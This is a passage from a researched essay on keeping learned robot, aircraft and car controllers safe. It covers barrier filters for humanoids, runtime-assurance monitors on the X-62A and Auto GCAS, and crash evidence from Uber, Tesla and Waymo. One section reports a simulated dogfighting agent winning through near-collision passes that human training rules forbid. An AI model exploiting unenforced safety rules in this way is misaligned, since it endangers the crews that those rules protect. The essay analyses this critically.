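A safety filter enforces this inequality by changing the controller's command as little as possible. If a policy outputs a command to move at 1.5 metres per second straight towards a pillar half a metre away, the filter reduces the speed to 0.5 metres per second. It does not change sideways motion, so the robot can still walk around the pillar. The guarantee depends on the robot moving as the filter's motion model predicts, but a humanoid sways and may have to finish a step before it can stop.

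In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) apply the filter during training and then remove it, aiming to teach the policy to produce safe movements by itself. In simulation, the policy outputs a movement, the filter corrects it if necessary, and the robot carries out the result. The policy loses points whenever its original movement violates the inequality, and loses more the further that movement is from the corrected one.

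The researchers, from the California Institute of Technology, first tested this on a simulated point that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. The table gives the success rates in 1,000 random environments.

| Training method | Success with the filter still running | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither filter nor penalty | – | 51.4% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
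| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

Without the filter, the policy trained with only the filter did worse than the policy with no safety training, apparently because it had come to depend on the corrections. Most of the improvement in unfiltered driving came from the penalty. Training with both the penalty and the filter gave 92.7 percent success, against 91.9 for the penalty alone, a difference that could easily be chance. The combination had a clearer advantage when the researchers added random disturbances to the motion, succeeding 91.7 percent of the time against 87.6 for the penalty alone. But removing the filter from the combined policy still raised its failures from 1 percent to 7.3 percent.

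The team then trained a G1 to avoid obstacles and climb stairs. The robot located obstacles with a depth camera and walked around them even when its commands would have led to a collision. For the stairs, h was the distance between the moving foot and the next riser. The robot climbed steps 30 cm high, but it caught its feet and stumbled when using a policy trained without the barrier. These were demonstrations, and the paper gives no collision or fall rate for the real robot.

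### A trained limit or a working filter

Yang and colleagues' proof covers a simplified robot whose commands satisfy the inequality at every step. Even that robot can cross the boundary slightly because the simulation advances in discrete time steps, although the possible error shrinks as the steps get shorter. Once the filter is removed, nothing enforces the inequality. The network may have learned to satisfy it almost everywhere, but the demonstrations do not measure how often it does so on hardware.

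The same laboratory had built a filter, *SHIELD* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025), that keeps running on the robot. It adjusts the requested walking velocity 100 times a second before the request reaches the G1's walking policy. Since the robot does not follow velocity commands exactly, the team recorded about six minutes of walking and trained a second network to predict the errors. The filter allows more room when the predicted errors are larger. It worked with both Unitree's built-in controller and one the team had trained, without retraining either. With SHIELD, the robot passed an obstacle without contact, whereas with an ordinary barrier filter it either hit the obstacle or took almost twice as long to pass.

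SHIELD provides a probabilistic guarantee, which is more than CBF-RL can offer on hardware. But the guarantee assumes that the robot's later errors will resemble the recorded ones, which may not hold on a different floor, and the full analysis covers only one obstacle. The guarantee also weakens over time. In simulation, each bound covered ten steps, or a tenth of a second. If the permitted risk were one in a thousand for each such period, the guarantee would only limit the risk over one minute to 60 percent, though the real risk could be far lower.

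CBF-RL has an advantage on the stairs, where the robot walked without seeing the steps. A filter on the real robot would need to know where the next riser was, while the simulator supplied this information during training. Yang and colleagues also cite limited onboard computing power and noisy sensors as reasons to remove the filter. The computing argument seems weak for a single obstacle, since their correction takes only a few arithmetic operations and SHIELD runs on the robot's own computer. Noisy sensors are a better reason, although a trained policy also relies on the camera to avoid obstacles.

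More elaborate filters need considerable computing power. *Shield-Loco* (2026) protects a four-legged robot by simulating its next five footsteps many times over, but even on a powerful graphics card it updates its plan only three times a second. A robot moving at one metre per second covers a third of a metre between updates. Researchers are still pursuing both approaches. *DODGER* (2026) trains a robot to avoid moving obstacles without a filter during operation, whereas *Chasing Autonomy* (2026) keeps a barrier constraint active above a learned running policy that can reach 3.3 metres per second. Engineers can also combine the two, and in the CBF-RL simulations the policy with both barrier training and a working filter had the highest success rate.

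Neither CBF-RL's obstacle avoidance nor SHIELD would have protected the man beside the fallen G1. Both treat the robot as a disc moving across the floor and control where it walks. SHIELD's safety margin extends 38 cm from the robot's centre of mass, which is less than the reach of a kick, and changing the walking velocity doesn't help when the robot is lying on its back. CBF-RL's stair experiment shows that a barrier can apply to a single foot. Protecting a bystander from a falling robot would require such barriers for all its limbs, and sensors that could still locate the person as the robot tumbled.

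## The X-62A fighter and the monitor that can overrule its flying software

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force has modified to imitate other aircraft and fly under the control of experimental software. Since December 2022, learned software has flown it through mock dogfights and other combat manoeuvres. SHIELD used a filter on a humanoid robot that could adjust the requests sent to a learned walking controller. The X-62A also needs protection from its learned software, but it moves much faster and carries people. Safety pilots and an automatic safety system protected the aircraft, so engineers could change the software from one day to the next.

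### Head-on passes in a simulator

The first of these flights belonged partly to Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. ACE aimed to increase trust in combat software and used dogfighting (close-range combat between aircraft) as its test problem. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes a preliminary contest that explored whether software agents could learn basic fighter manoeuvres.

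The final of the AlphaDogfight Trials took place in August 2020. In simulated dogfights, an agent from Heron Systems defeated the agents of seven other companies and then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). Aviation Today (2020) reports that the agent had perfect information about both aircraft, which never happens in real combat.

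The agent also flew in ways that human training rules forbid. According to the Center for Public Integrity, the agent turned straight towards its opponents, fired its gun and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. Pilots in training normally have to stay 500 feet apart. Air Force Magazine reports that the agent kept within the F-16's physical limits but did not have to follow the 500-foot rule or a limit on the angle for firing the gun, and that this helped it win.

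The contest did not impose these rules on the agent. But a tactic that depends on near misses, which are harmless in a simulator, could kill two crews in real aircraft. Penalizing close passes during training would discourage them but, as with the humanoid that might hit a bystander, would not rule them out.

### Twenty-one flights and 100,000 lines of changes

AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, reports 12 flights of the X-62A between 1 and 16 December 2022. ACE shared the flights with an AFRL programme on longer-range combat, and all the opponents were simulated. Engineers could switch between the two programmes' agents in minutes. They could also revise an agent after a flight and fly it again within hours, which an AFRL official credited to the aircraft's "safety trip system". AFRL does not describe this system, but a safety trip normally disconnects experimental software when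 the aircraft crosses a set limit.

ACE had completed 21 flights by September 2023, according to DefenseScoop (2024). FLYING reports that engineers retrained the software daily, updating it overnight and flying it the next morning. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports changes to more than 100,000 lines of "flight-critical" software, or nearly 5,000 per flight. He does not say how many of those lines were in the agents and how many were in the software around them.

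In September 2023, the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have met in 1.1 seconds on a collision course. Safety pilots in the X-62A could disengage the software at any time, but a second is very little time for a person to recognize and correct a mistake.

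Kohler writes that the safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights. That is encouraging, but it covers only the dogfights, and he does not say how many there were, whether the automatic safety system ever intervened, or who won. The flights showed publicly that learned software could fly a fighter close to another aircraft without an accident, but not how well it fought.

The flights are also weak evidence of how often the software would fail. By the 3/N rule, 21 flights without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about one in seven, assuming the software stayed the same. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, flew in the aircraft while the software controlled it on 2 May 2024, according to Johns Hopkins APL, a research laboratory that worked on ACE. His confidence must have rested largely on the protections around the software, since its flight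 record was short.

### Checking that the backup still works

Runtime assurance allows engineers to use a controller that they cannot verify, provided they can verify something simpler beside it. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe several versions. One common version repeats these steps many times a second:

1. The learned controller proposes a command.
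2. The monitor uses a model of the aircraft to predict its position and speed a moment later if it carries out that command.
3. Starting from this predicted state, the monitor simulates a backup manoeuvre, such as levelling the wings and climbing. It checks that the manoeuvre would cross no safety limit and would end somewhere the aircraft could remain safe, for instance flying in a level circle.
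4. If the backup would succeed, the learned controller's command goes through unchanged.
5. If the backup would fail, the monitor rejects the command and the backup controller takes over immediately.

Step 5 is safe because the monitor accepted the last command only after finding that the backup would work from the state the aircraft is in now. As long as the aircraft starts in a safe state and the model is right, the backup will always work.

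Using a monitor gives provable bounds without requiring a proof about the network itself, like the one Reluplex provided for collision avoidance. Engineers can retrain the network overnight without verifying the monitor again, but they still need new evidence of how well the network flies. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that runtime assurance doesn't replace the need for some confidence in the main controller.

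A monitor can also permit more than a fixed authority limit would. A fixed cap on dive angle would have to be strict enough for low altitude, so it would restrict the aircraft needlessly at 30,000 feet. The monitor can allow a steep dive there and reject the same dive near the ground.

The idea goes back to the Simplex architecture of the computer scientist Lui Sha. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation Sha supervised, traces it to his 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* and describes it as a switch between a high-assurance and a high-performance controller. Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* illustrates the principle with two sorting programs, a fast one that is too complicated to verify and a slow one that has been proved correct. The computer runs the fast program and checks whether the result is in order, which is much easier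 than sorting. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The fast program may only rearrange the items, so it cannot pass the check by deleting some of them.

A flight command is harder to check than a sorted list, because the correct command for a given moment may be unknown. Sha proposes checking whether the aircraft would remain recoverable after the command. His practical example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary controller that uses rules developed for the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary one can stabilize. Neither controller is learned. Sha counts human operators among the complex components that a system must use but cannot verify.

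### Braking before a wall

A car driving straight at a wall needs the same kind of check, and the calculation is short. The backup here is full braking. If the car's speed is v, its braking is a, and the brakes take t seconds to respond, the car needs this distance to stop:

d = vt + v²/(2a)

At 10 metres per second, with braking of 5 m/s² and a delay of 0.2 seconds, the car travels 2 metres before the brakes respond and another 10 metres before it stops. The monitor must therefore act at least 12 metres from the wall.

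The monitor also has to predict the car's position and speed at the next check. Suppose it checks ten times a second and the car is 13.5 metres from the wall. If the controller proposes to hold the car's speed, the car will be 12.5 metres away at the next check and can still stop, so the monitor accepts. If the controller proposes to accelerate at 3 m/s², the car will be slightly less than 12.5 metres away, moving at 10.3 metres per second, and will need almost 12.7 metres to stop, so the monitor brakes now.

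The calculation so far assumes the braking is known exactly. On a road that may be wet, the monitor has to plan for the weakest braking it might get. The table shows the effect, with the same delay of 0.2 seconds.

| Weakest braking the monitor allows for | Distance at which it must act, at 10 m/s | Highest speed it can permit 12 m from the wall |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 12 m | 10 m/s |
| 4 m/s² | 14.5 m | 9.0 m/s |
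| 3 m/s² | 18.7 m | 7.9 m/s |
| 2.5 m/s² | 22 m | 7.3 m/s |

If the monitor allows for a deceleration of 2.5 m/s² but the road is dry, the car stops 10 metres short of the wall. The learned controller might have been able to use those 10 metres safely, but the monitor could not determine that. A better estimate of the road's grip would recover some of the lost performance without changing the learned controller.

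### Saving F-16s without annoying their pilots

Ordinary F-16s have carried a system of this kind since 2014, but it overrules a human pilot instead of a learned controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the aircraft's predicted recovery path with a digital map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g.

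Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016 in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9g. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor was shouting at him over the radio to recover when Auto GCAS took over and pulled the aircraft out of the dive, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Lockheed Martin, which makes the system, counted ten pilots and nine F-16s saved by May 2020, according to Defence Blog. More than 600 aircraft had the system at the time. The count is good evidence that the system works, but it leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent.

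The designers' first requirement was to do no harm, their second was not to interfere, and their third was to prevent collisions. The system stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, and the pilot can interrupt a recovery or turn the whole system off. These rules give up some protection, but one pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, which would remove its protection entirely.

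To define "unnecessary", researchers in 1995 asked pilots to fly towards the ground and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. Under the limit they set from the results, Auto GCAS does not count as a nuisance if it acts no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment when a recovery would still clear the ground, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

The same limit would give the car 15 extra metres at 10 metres per second. On a dry road, the monitor could start braking anywhere between 27 and 12 metres from the wall without annoying the driver. But if it had to allow for braking weaker than 2 m/s², it would need more than 27 metres and would sometimes brake too early for the driver. At that speed, it could then satisfy both requirements only if there were less uncertainty about the brakes.

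Pilots also trusted Auto GCAS because they recognized its manoeuvre. It rolled the aircraft level and pulled up, as they were trained to do, so its action was predictable as well as safe. An optimizer might find a recovery that lost less altitude, but it could alarm pilots much more.

### Fourteen attempts to cross a limit

A sudden switch to a backup can be rough. If the aircraft returns to the main controller as soon as it is safe, the two controllers may also alternate rapidly near the limit. Auto GCAS avoids this by holding its recovery until the path ahead is clear. Another solution is to mix the two commands gradually, and in September 2024 researchers tested a monitor called Guardrails that did this on the X-62A. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, give the rule as

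command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command, where λ = e^(−βh)

Here h is the smallest margin that the backup manoeuvre would leave if it started now, and β sets how early the backup starts to take effect. As the margin shrinks from a large value to zero, λ rises from nearly 0 to 1, and full control passes gradually from the pilot to the backup. Suppose λ is one half at a margin of 500 feet. The pilot commands 0.2g to push the nose down, while the backup commands 1.4g. The aircraft receives 0.8g, so it still curves downward, but less sharply. At zero margin it receives the full 1.4g.

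The backup maneuver was a level 180-degree turn. Over five flights and 14 test scenarios, a human pilot tried to fly below 18,700 feet, above 22,700 feet and outside a permitted area. Guardrails kept the aircraft within all of these limits, sometimes by rolling it opposite to the pilot's command.

The tests also showed the drawbacks of a simple model. Guardrails limited the commanded load to 4g, but the measured load briefly exceeded this by a fraction of a g because the real control system responded in a more complicated way than the model assumed. A safety margin below 4g would probably have prevented this but made the aircraft slightly less agile. Guardrails also began to intervene fairly far above the altitude floor. When the pilot kept pushing against the floor, the aircraft bobbed gently up and down as control passed back and forth between the pilot and the backup. The team could have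 reduced the bobbing by giving the pilot less control near the limit, but chose not to.

Fourteen successes are a small sample, and Singletary now runs a company that sells safety software of this kind. No learned controller flew in these tests. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* presents the method as suitable for people and software, and in principle the proof covers any source of commands. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), a related monitor had steered a simulated X-62A, flown by a network trained with reinforcement learning, away from another aircraft. A network might still expose weaknesses in the model that a test pilot would not, since it can change its commands much faster.

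### When the monitor is wrong

Hobbs and colleagues accept that a monitor's guarantee holds only if the machine behaves much as its model predicts. If the car's monitor assumes braking of 5 m/s² and the brakes deliver only 4, the monitor will act 12 metres from the wall, as designed, but the car will still hit it at 4.5 metres per second. Engineers can plan for a range of possible behaviour, as in the table, but they have to choose the range.

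Sensor errors have a similar effect. If the car's position could be wrong by 1 metre and its speed by half a metre per second, the monitor must act about 14 metres from the wall, even if the car's braking is known exactly. A sensor that fails completely can make the backup itself dangerous. With a faulty navigation unit, Auto GCAS might roll an aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore checks its own inputs and stays inactive when a supporting system has failed, which leaves the pilot without its protection.

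The backup must also work in every state where the monitor may switch to it. This is harder for machines without a safe stop, such as humanoids in mid-stride. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, but it can circle if it has enough speed. Auto GCAS does not start a recovery when the aircraft is flying too slowly. Guardrails did not control speed, and the X-62A lost speed rapidly in some tests. Singletary and colleagues therefore suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack.

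Backups can also conflict, for example when an aircraft is about to hit the ground and leave its permitted area at the same time. One design handles the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would, so the aircraft may cross the boundary while avoiding the ground. A single monitor that handles both dangers together can find a better manoeuvre, but Hobbs and colleagues note that it costs much more and takes longer to develop.

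In a dogfight, the monitor must also predict the movements of another aircraft, whereas the F-16's terrain map is fixed. The monitor may act too late if it assumes the opponent will fly straight, but allowing for every turn the opponent could make may rule out most of the manoeuvres that a dogfight requires.

Even a perfect monitor enforces only the limits programmed into it. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that earlier monitors focus on dangers such as collisions and do not check whether a vehicle can still complete its task. A fighter's monitor that checked only altitude and airspace limits would not detect that the software was using a hopeless tactic or pursuing the wrong aircraft.

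### A real sensor in 2026

The early flights left out much of what makes air combat difficult. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), written by a test pilot, lists real sensors, uncooperative opponents and contested conditions among the things missing from the X-62A's work.

Lockheed Martin has since flown its own agents on the aircraft. In February 2026, it announced that an agent trained in simulation had performed missile-evasion manoeuvres, according to Army Recognition. *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026), which the company released in August, reports 27 intercepts over eight flights. An infrared sensor on the X-62A tracked a real T-38 jet and passed the data to the agent, which flew the fighter into position. Earlier tests had given agents simulated target data, so this removed part of the advantage that Heron's agent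 had in 2020. The company does not say how many intercepts the agent attempted, or whether a pilot or monitor had to intervene.

If the monitor also relies on the real sensor to keep the two aircraft apart, one tracking error could mislead both the agent and the monitor. The X-62A has a pilot on board who could notice such an error, but the Air Force's planned fleet of more than a thousand Collaborative Combat Aircraft will be uncrewed.

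## Cars that drive by neural network

The X-62A's safety pilots watched its software during short, carefully planned flights. In 2018 Uber gave much the same job to a single employee behind the wheel of a self-driving test car that repeated an 11-mile loop through Tempe, Arizona. On the evening of 18 March, the car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Several rules written into the car's software contributed to the crash, including one Uber had added to stop the car from braking erratically. Since then some companies have handed much more of the driving to neural networks, and they disagree about how much explicit checking a network needs.

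### Five and a half seconds in Tempe

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's records. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) on a lit road with a 45 mph limit. It detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, early enough to stop without hard braking.

| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
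|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane and nowhere by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

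Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving sideways. It also assigned each kind of object a typical goal, so it predicted that a bicycle in a traffic lane would ride along that lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because the design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

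The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software held back the brakes for one second while it rechecked the hazard and searched for another path, or until the operator took over. Uber called this "action suppression" and said it worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently and unnecessarily. The worry was reasonable, because in 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle had hit the test car from behind, although false alarms may not have caused those collisions.

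After that second, the software would brake only if it could still avoid the collision within its limits. It could not, so 0.2 seconds before the impact it sounded its first alert and began to slow the car gently. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, touched the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

By a rough calculation, removing the delay alone would have achieved little, and the discarded positions probably mattered more. When the delay began, the car was about 22 metres from the woman. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have cut the impact speed to under 20 mph, but the limit on how fast the braking could build up would have kept it at about 35 mph. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away and could have stopped in 42 metres within both limits if the software had understood where she was going. The delay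 and the limits then prevented the hard braking that could have reduced the harm.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming perfect sensors. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. With this simple, separate backup switched off, the only one left was the human operator. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have avoided or softened the crash, and it criticized Uber for supervising its operators poorly and for removing the second operator from each car. Uber later changed its software to keep an object's history when the classification changed and allowed it to brake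 hard even when that could only reduce the impact. It also made Volvo's system available again.

### One network or several parts

Uber's software was modular. One part detected and classified objects, another predicted their paths, and a third planned the car's motion. Engineers can train some of these parts and write others by hand. The design is modular because the parts pass each other information that people can read, such as "bicycle, 30 metres ahead, moving left". Investigators could compile the Tempe timeline because the car had recorded these messages.

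An end-to-end system uses a single network that takes in camera images and puts out steering and speed, or a short path for the car to follow. The usual starting point is imitation of human drivers:

choose θ to minimize Σ (π(oₜ) − uₜ)²

Here oₜ is what the cameras recorded at time t, uₜ is what the human driver did, and π is the network with its adjustable numbers θ. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), Bojarski and colleagues at Nvidia taught a network to steer in this way from about 72 hours of driving. Good drivers rarely drift towards the edge of the road, so their recordings contain few examples of how to get back. The team therefore mounted an extra camera on each side and paired these off-centre views with the steering that would return the car to the middle of its lane.

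After a crash, engineers can alter the recorded images, for instance by erasing a parked van, and see whether the network's command changes. But the network may have no internal signal that corresponds to "bicycle", so if the car hit a bicycle, they cannot easily tell whether the network failed to detect it or detected it and predicted its path wrongly.

The two designs overlap in practice. *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes a network whose parts track objects, predict their movement and plan a route, all trained together to improve the final plan. People can read the network's intermediate outputs, but these do not prove why the car turned, because a later part may use information that does not appear in them.

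### Tesla, Waymo and Mobileye

Tesla moved furthest towards a single network. Version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, which reached many customers in early 2024, replaced over 300,000 lines of code for driving on city streets with an end-to-end network trained on millions of video clips, according to the release notes. The system is supervised in customers' cars, so the driver has to watch the road and remains responsible.

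Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis that rely heavily on learned models. These models interpret data from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner), predict what other road users will do and propose a path. In a December 2025 account of its system, Waymo said that a separate onboard layer checks the proposed path before the car follows it. The company has published far less about this layer than researchers have about the X-62A's monitors, so outsiders cannot tell how many errors it would catch.

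Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance technology, has published its rules for such a check. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) set them out as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, partly because no company could drive enough miles to demonstrate the safety they wanted. RSS lets any planner, learned or not, choose the manoeuvre, and limits what it may choose. The rule for following another car requires a gap of at least

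d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

where vᵣ is the speed of the car behind and v_f that of the car in front. The car behind takes ρ seconds to respond, may be accelerating at up to a until then, and afterwards brakes at b or harder. The car in front brakes no harder than B. The first two terms give the distance covered before the car behind responds, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the distance in which the car in front can stop.

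Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². Then

d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres

or about two seconds of driving. If the car behind could also count on braking at 8 m/s², the gap would shrink to 12.8 metres. Over two thirds of the 40 metres therefore comes from assuming that the car in front might brake twice as hard as the one behind. In heavy traffic other drivers will tend to move into a gap that long, and the car will have to fall back each time. Engineers can choose bolder values, but then the guarantee fails if the road turns out to be wet.

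Once the gap falls below d, the car must brake at b or harder after its response time. If it always does so and the assumptions hold, it provably cannot run into the car in front. Other rules cover cutting in, right of way and places with poor visibility. RSS guarantees only that the car will not cause a crash, since no rule for one car can stop another from hitting it. The guarantee also depends on accurate measurements of where everything is and how fast it is moving. In Tempe the software repeatedly lost track of the woman's movement, and the RSS formula would also have given the wrong answer if it had used a speed of zero.

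### What 271 million driverless miles show

Waymo has published the newest large comparison with human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The crash data for human drivers come from police records and cover passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding motorways. The data are weighted towards the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Both columns count crashes regardless of fault.

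| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The first row corresponds to about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo's advantage was greatest at intersections, with 15 injury crashes between vehicles instead of an expected 404. It was much smaller in rear-end crashes, with 88 instead of 169.

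Waymo chose the method, and some of its choices affect the size of the estimated reduction. It raised the human injury crash rate by assuming that people don't report 32 percent of injury crashes to the police. Without that correction, the 82 percent reduction would be about 74 percent. The human rates also vary widely between cities, from 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, while Waymo's own rates were 0.56 and 0.67. The estimated reduction is therefore 71 percent in Phoenix and 90 percent in San Francisco.

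Empty cars also make the injury figures look better, because a crash has fewer people to injure however the car drives. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) analysed the crash reports that operators of automated vehicles must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. About half of the driverless cars that crashed had no passengers. Among crashes serious enough to compare with police records, someone was hurt in 44 percent of those with passengers aboard and 14 percent of those without. This probably explains only a modest part of Waymo's advantage, because airbag deployments, which depend much less on who is aboard, fell by the same 82 percent.

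Evidence from outside the company also favors Waymo. Jang cites a 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, which found 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes for driverless Waymo cars than for human drivers in the same areas and years. Insurance claims are a further check because people file them whether or not the police come. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a comparison over 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which property damage claims were 88 percent lower and injury claims 92 percent lower than for human drivers. Compared with newer cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were still 86 and 90 percent. Waymo worked with the reinsurer Swiss Re on this research, so it is not fully independent.

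Jang's own analysis compares the types of crash that driverless cars have, so it needs no mileage data. In fairly serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them. For human-driven cars the two numbers are equal. Other drivers may be failing to foresee when a robotaxi will brake, which would make the ratio look too good, but Jang found no sign of this in how the cars were moving at impact. A language model classified the crash types from descriptions written by the operators, and its classifications tended to reflect the operators' point of view. It identified only seven of the 26 crashes in which the recorded contact points showed the automated car striking the other vehicle, so Jang based the rear-end result on the contact points instead.

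Waymo's 271 million miles are still a small sample for comparing death rates. American drivers as a whole have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so chance would have a large effect on any comparison. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also point to the limited conditions, since the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The miles also come from many versions of the software, and any differences between them don't show in the total.

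None of this carries over to automated driving in general. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track. The system showed 6 of 14 basic driving competencies and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly a thousand times as often as an average human driver. Because Autoware is modular, these results show that readable parts alone do not make a car safe.

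Tesla publishes crash figures for supervised Full Self-Driving, which measure how safely the software and a human driver perform together. A driver who takes over in time to prevent a collision improves the figures, but this isn't evidence that the software is safe. The figures aren't directly comparable with Waymo's, which cover software driving alone and on different roads.

### Driving past school buses

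In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around the front of it and down its left side while children were getting off. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week by then, and NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably already happened.

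Waymo found the cause that same month while investigating a rise in such events, and its explanation appears in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A feature kept the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. It had caused no such trouble until a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes classified itself as blocking the bus and drove on to clear the way.

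An improvement to one part of the system had therefore triggered a fault in another part that nobody had altered. Readable interfaces helped engineers find the fault quickly but did not prevent it. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo released a fix so that making way for a bus no longer took priority over waiting for it. In December it filed a formal recall covering 3,067 vehicles. By then it knew of 12 police citations connected with the fault and no collisions. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers.

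Cameras on Austin school district buses recorded at least four more violations between the November update and late January, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. The August release may not account for all the earlier violations either. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports nine in Atlanta since May 2025, and any that took place in the spring or summer must have had another cause.

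An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car correctly stopped for a bus on the other side of the road, then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop signs. The recall had corrected how the car weighed two duties, but here the system was uncertain whether it had detected a school bus with active signals, and the assistant gave the wrong answer. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports that Waymo had met the school district in December to review its buses' light patterns, which suggests that recognizing the signals was a known difficulty.

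On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened another inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the correction was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The lack of citations is encouraging, but few school buses run during the summer holidays, which make up a good part of that period, and a car can break the law without being cited.

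So the November correction did not solve the problem, though later changes may have. Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, had already concluded in January, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, that the recall "failed to fully address the issue". Waymo had found and corrected a real cause, but it mistakenly treated that cause as the whole explanation before footage from the buses' cameras had confirmed it.

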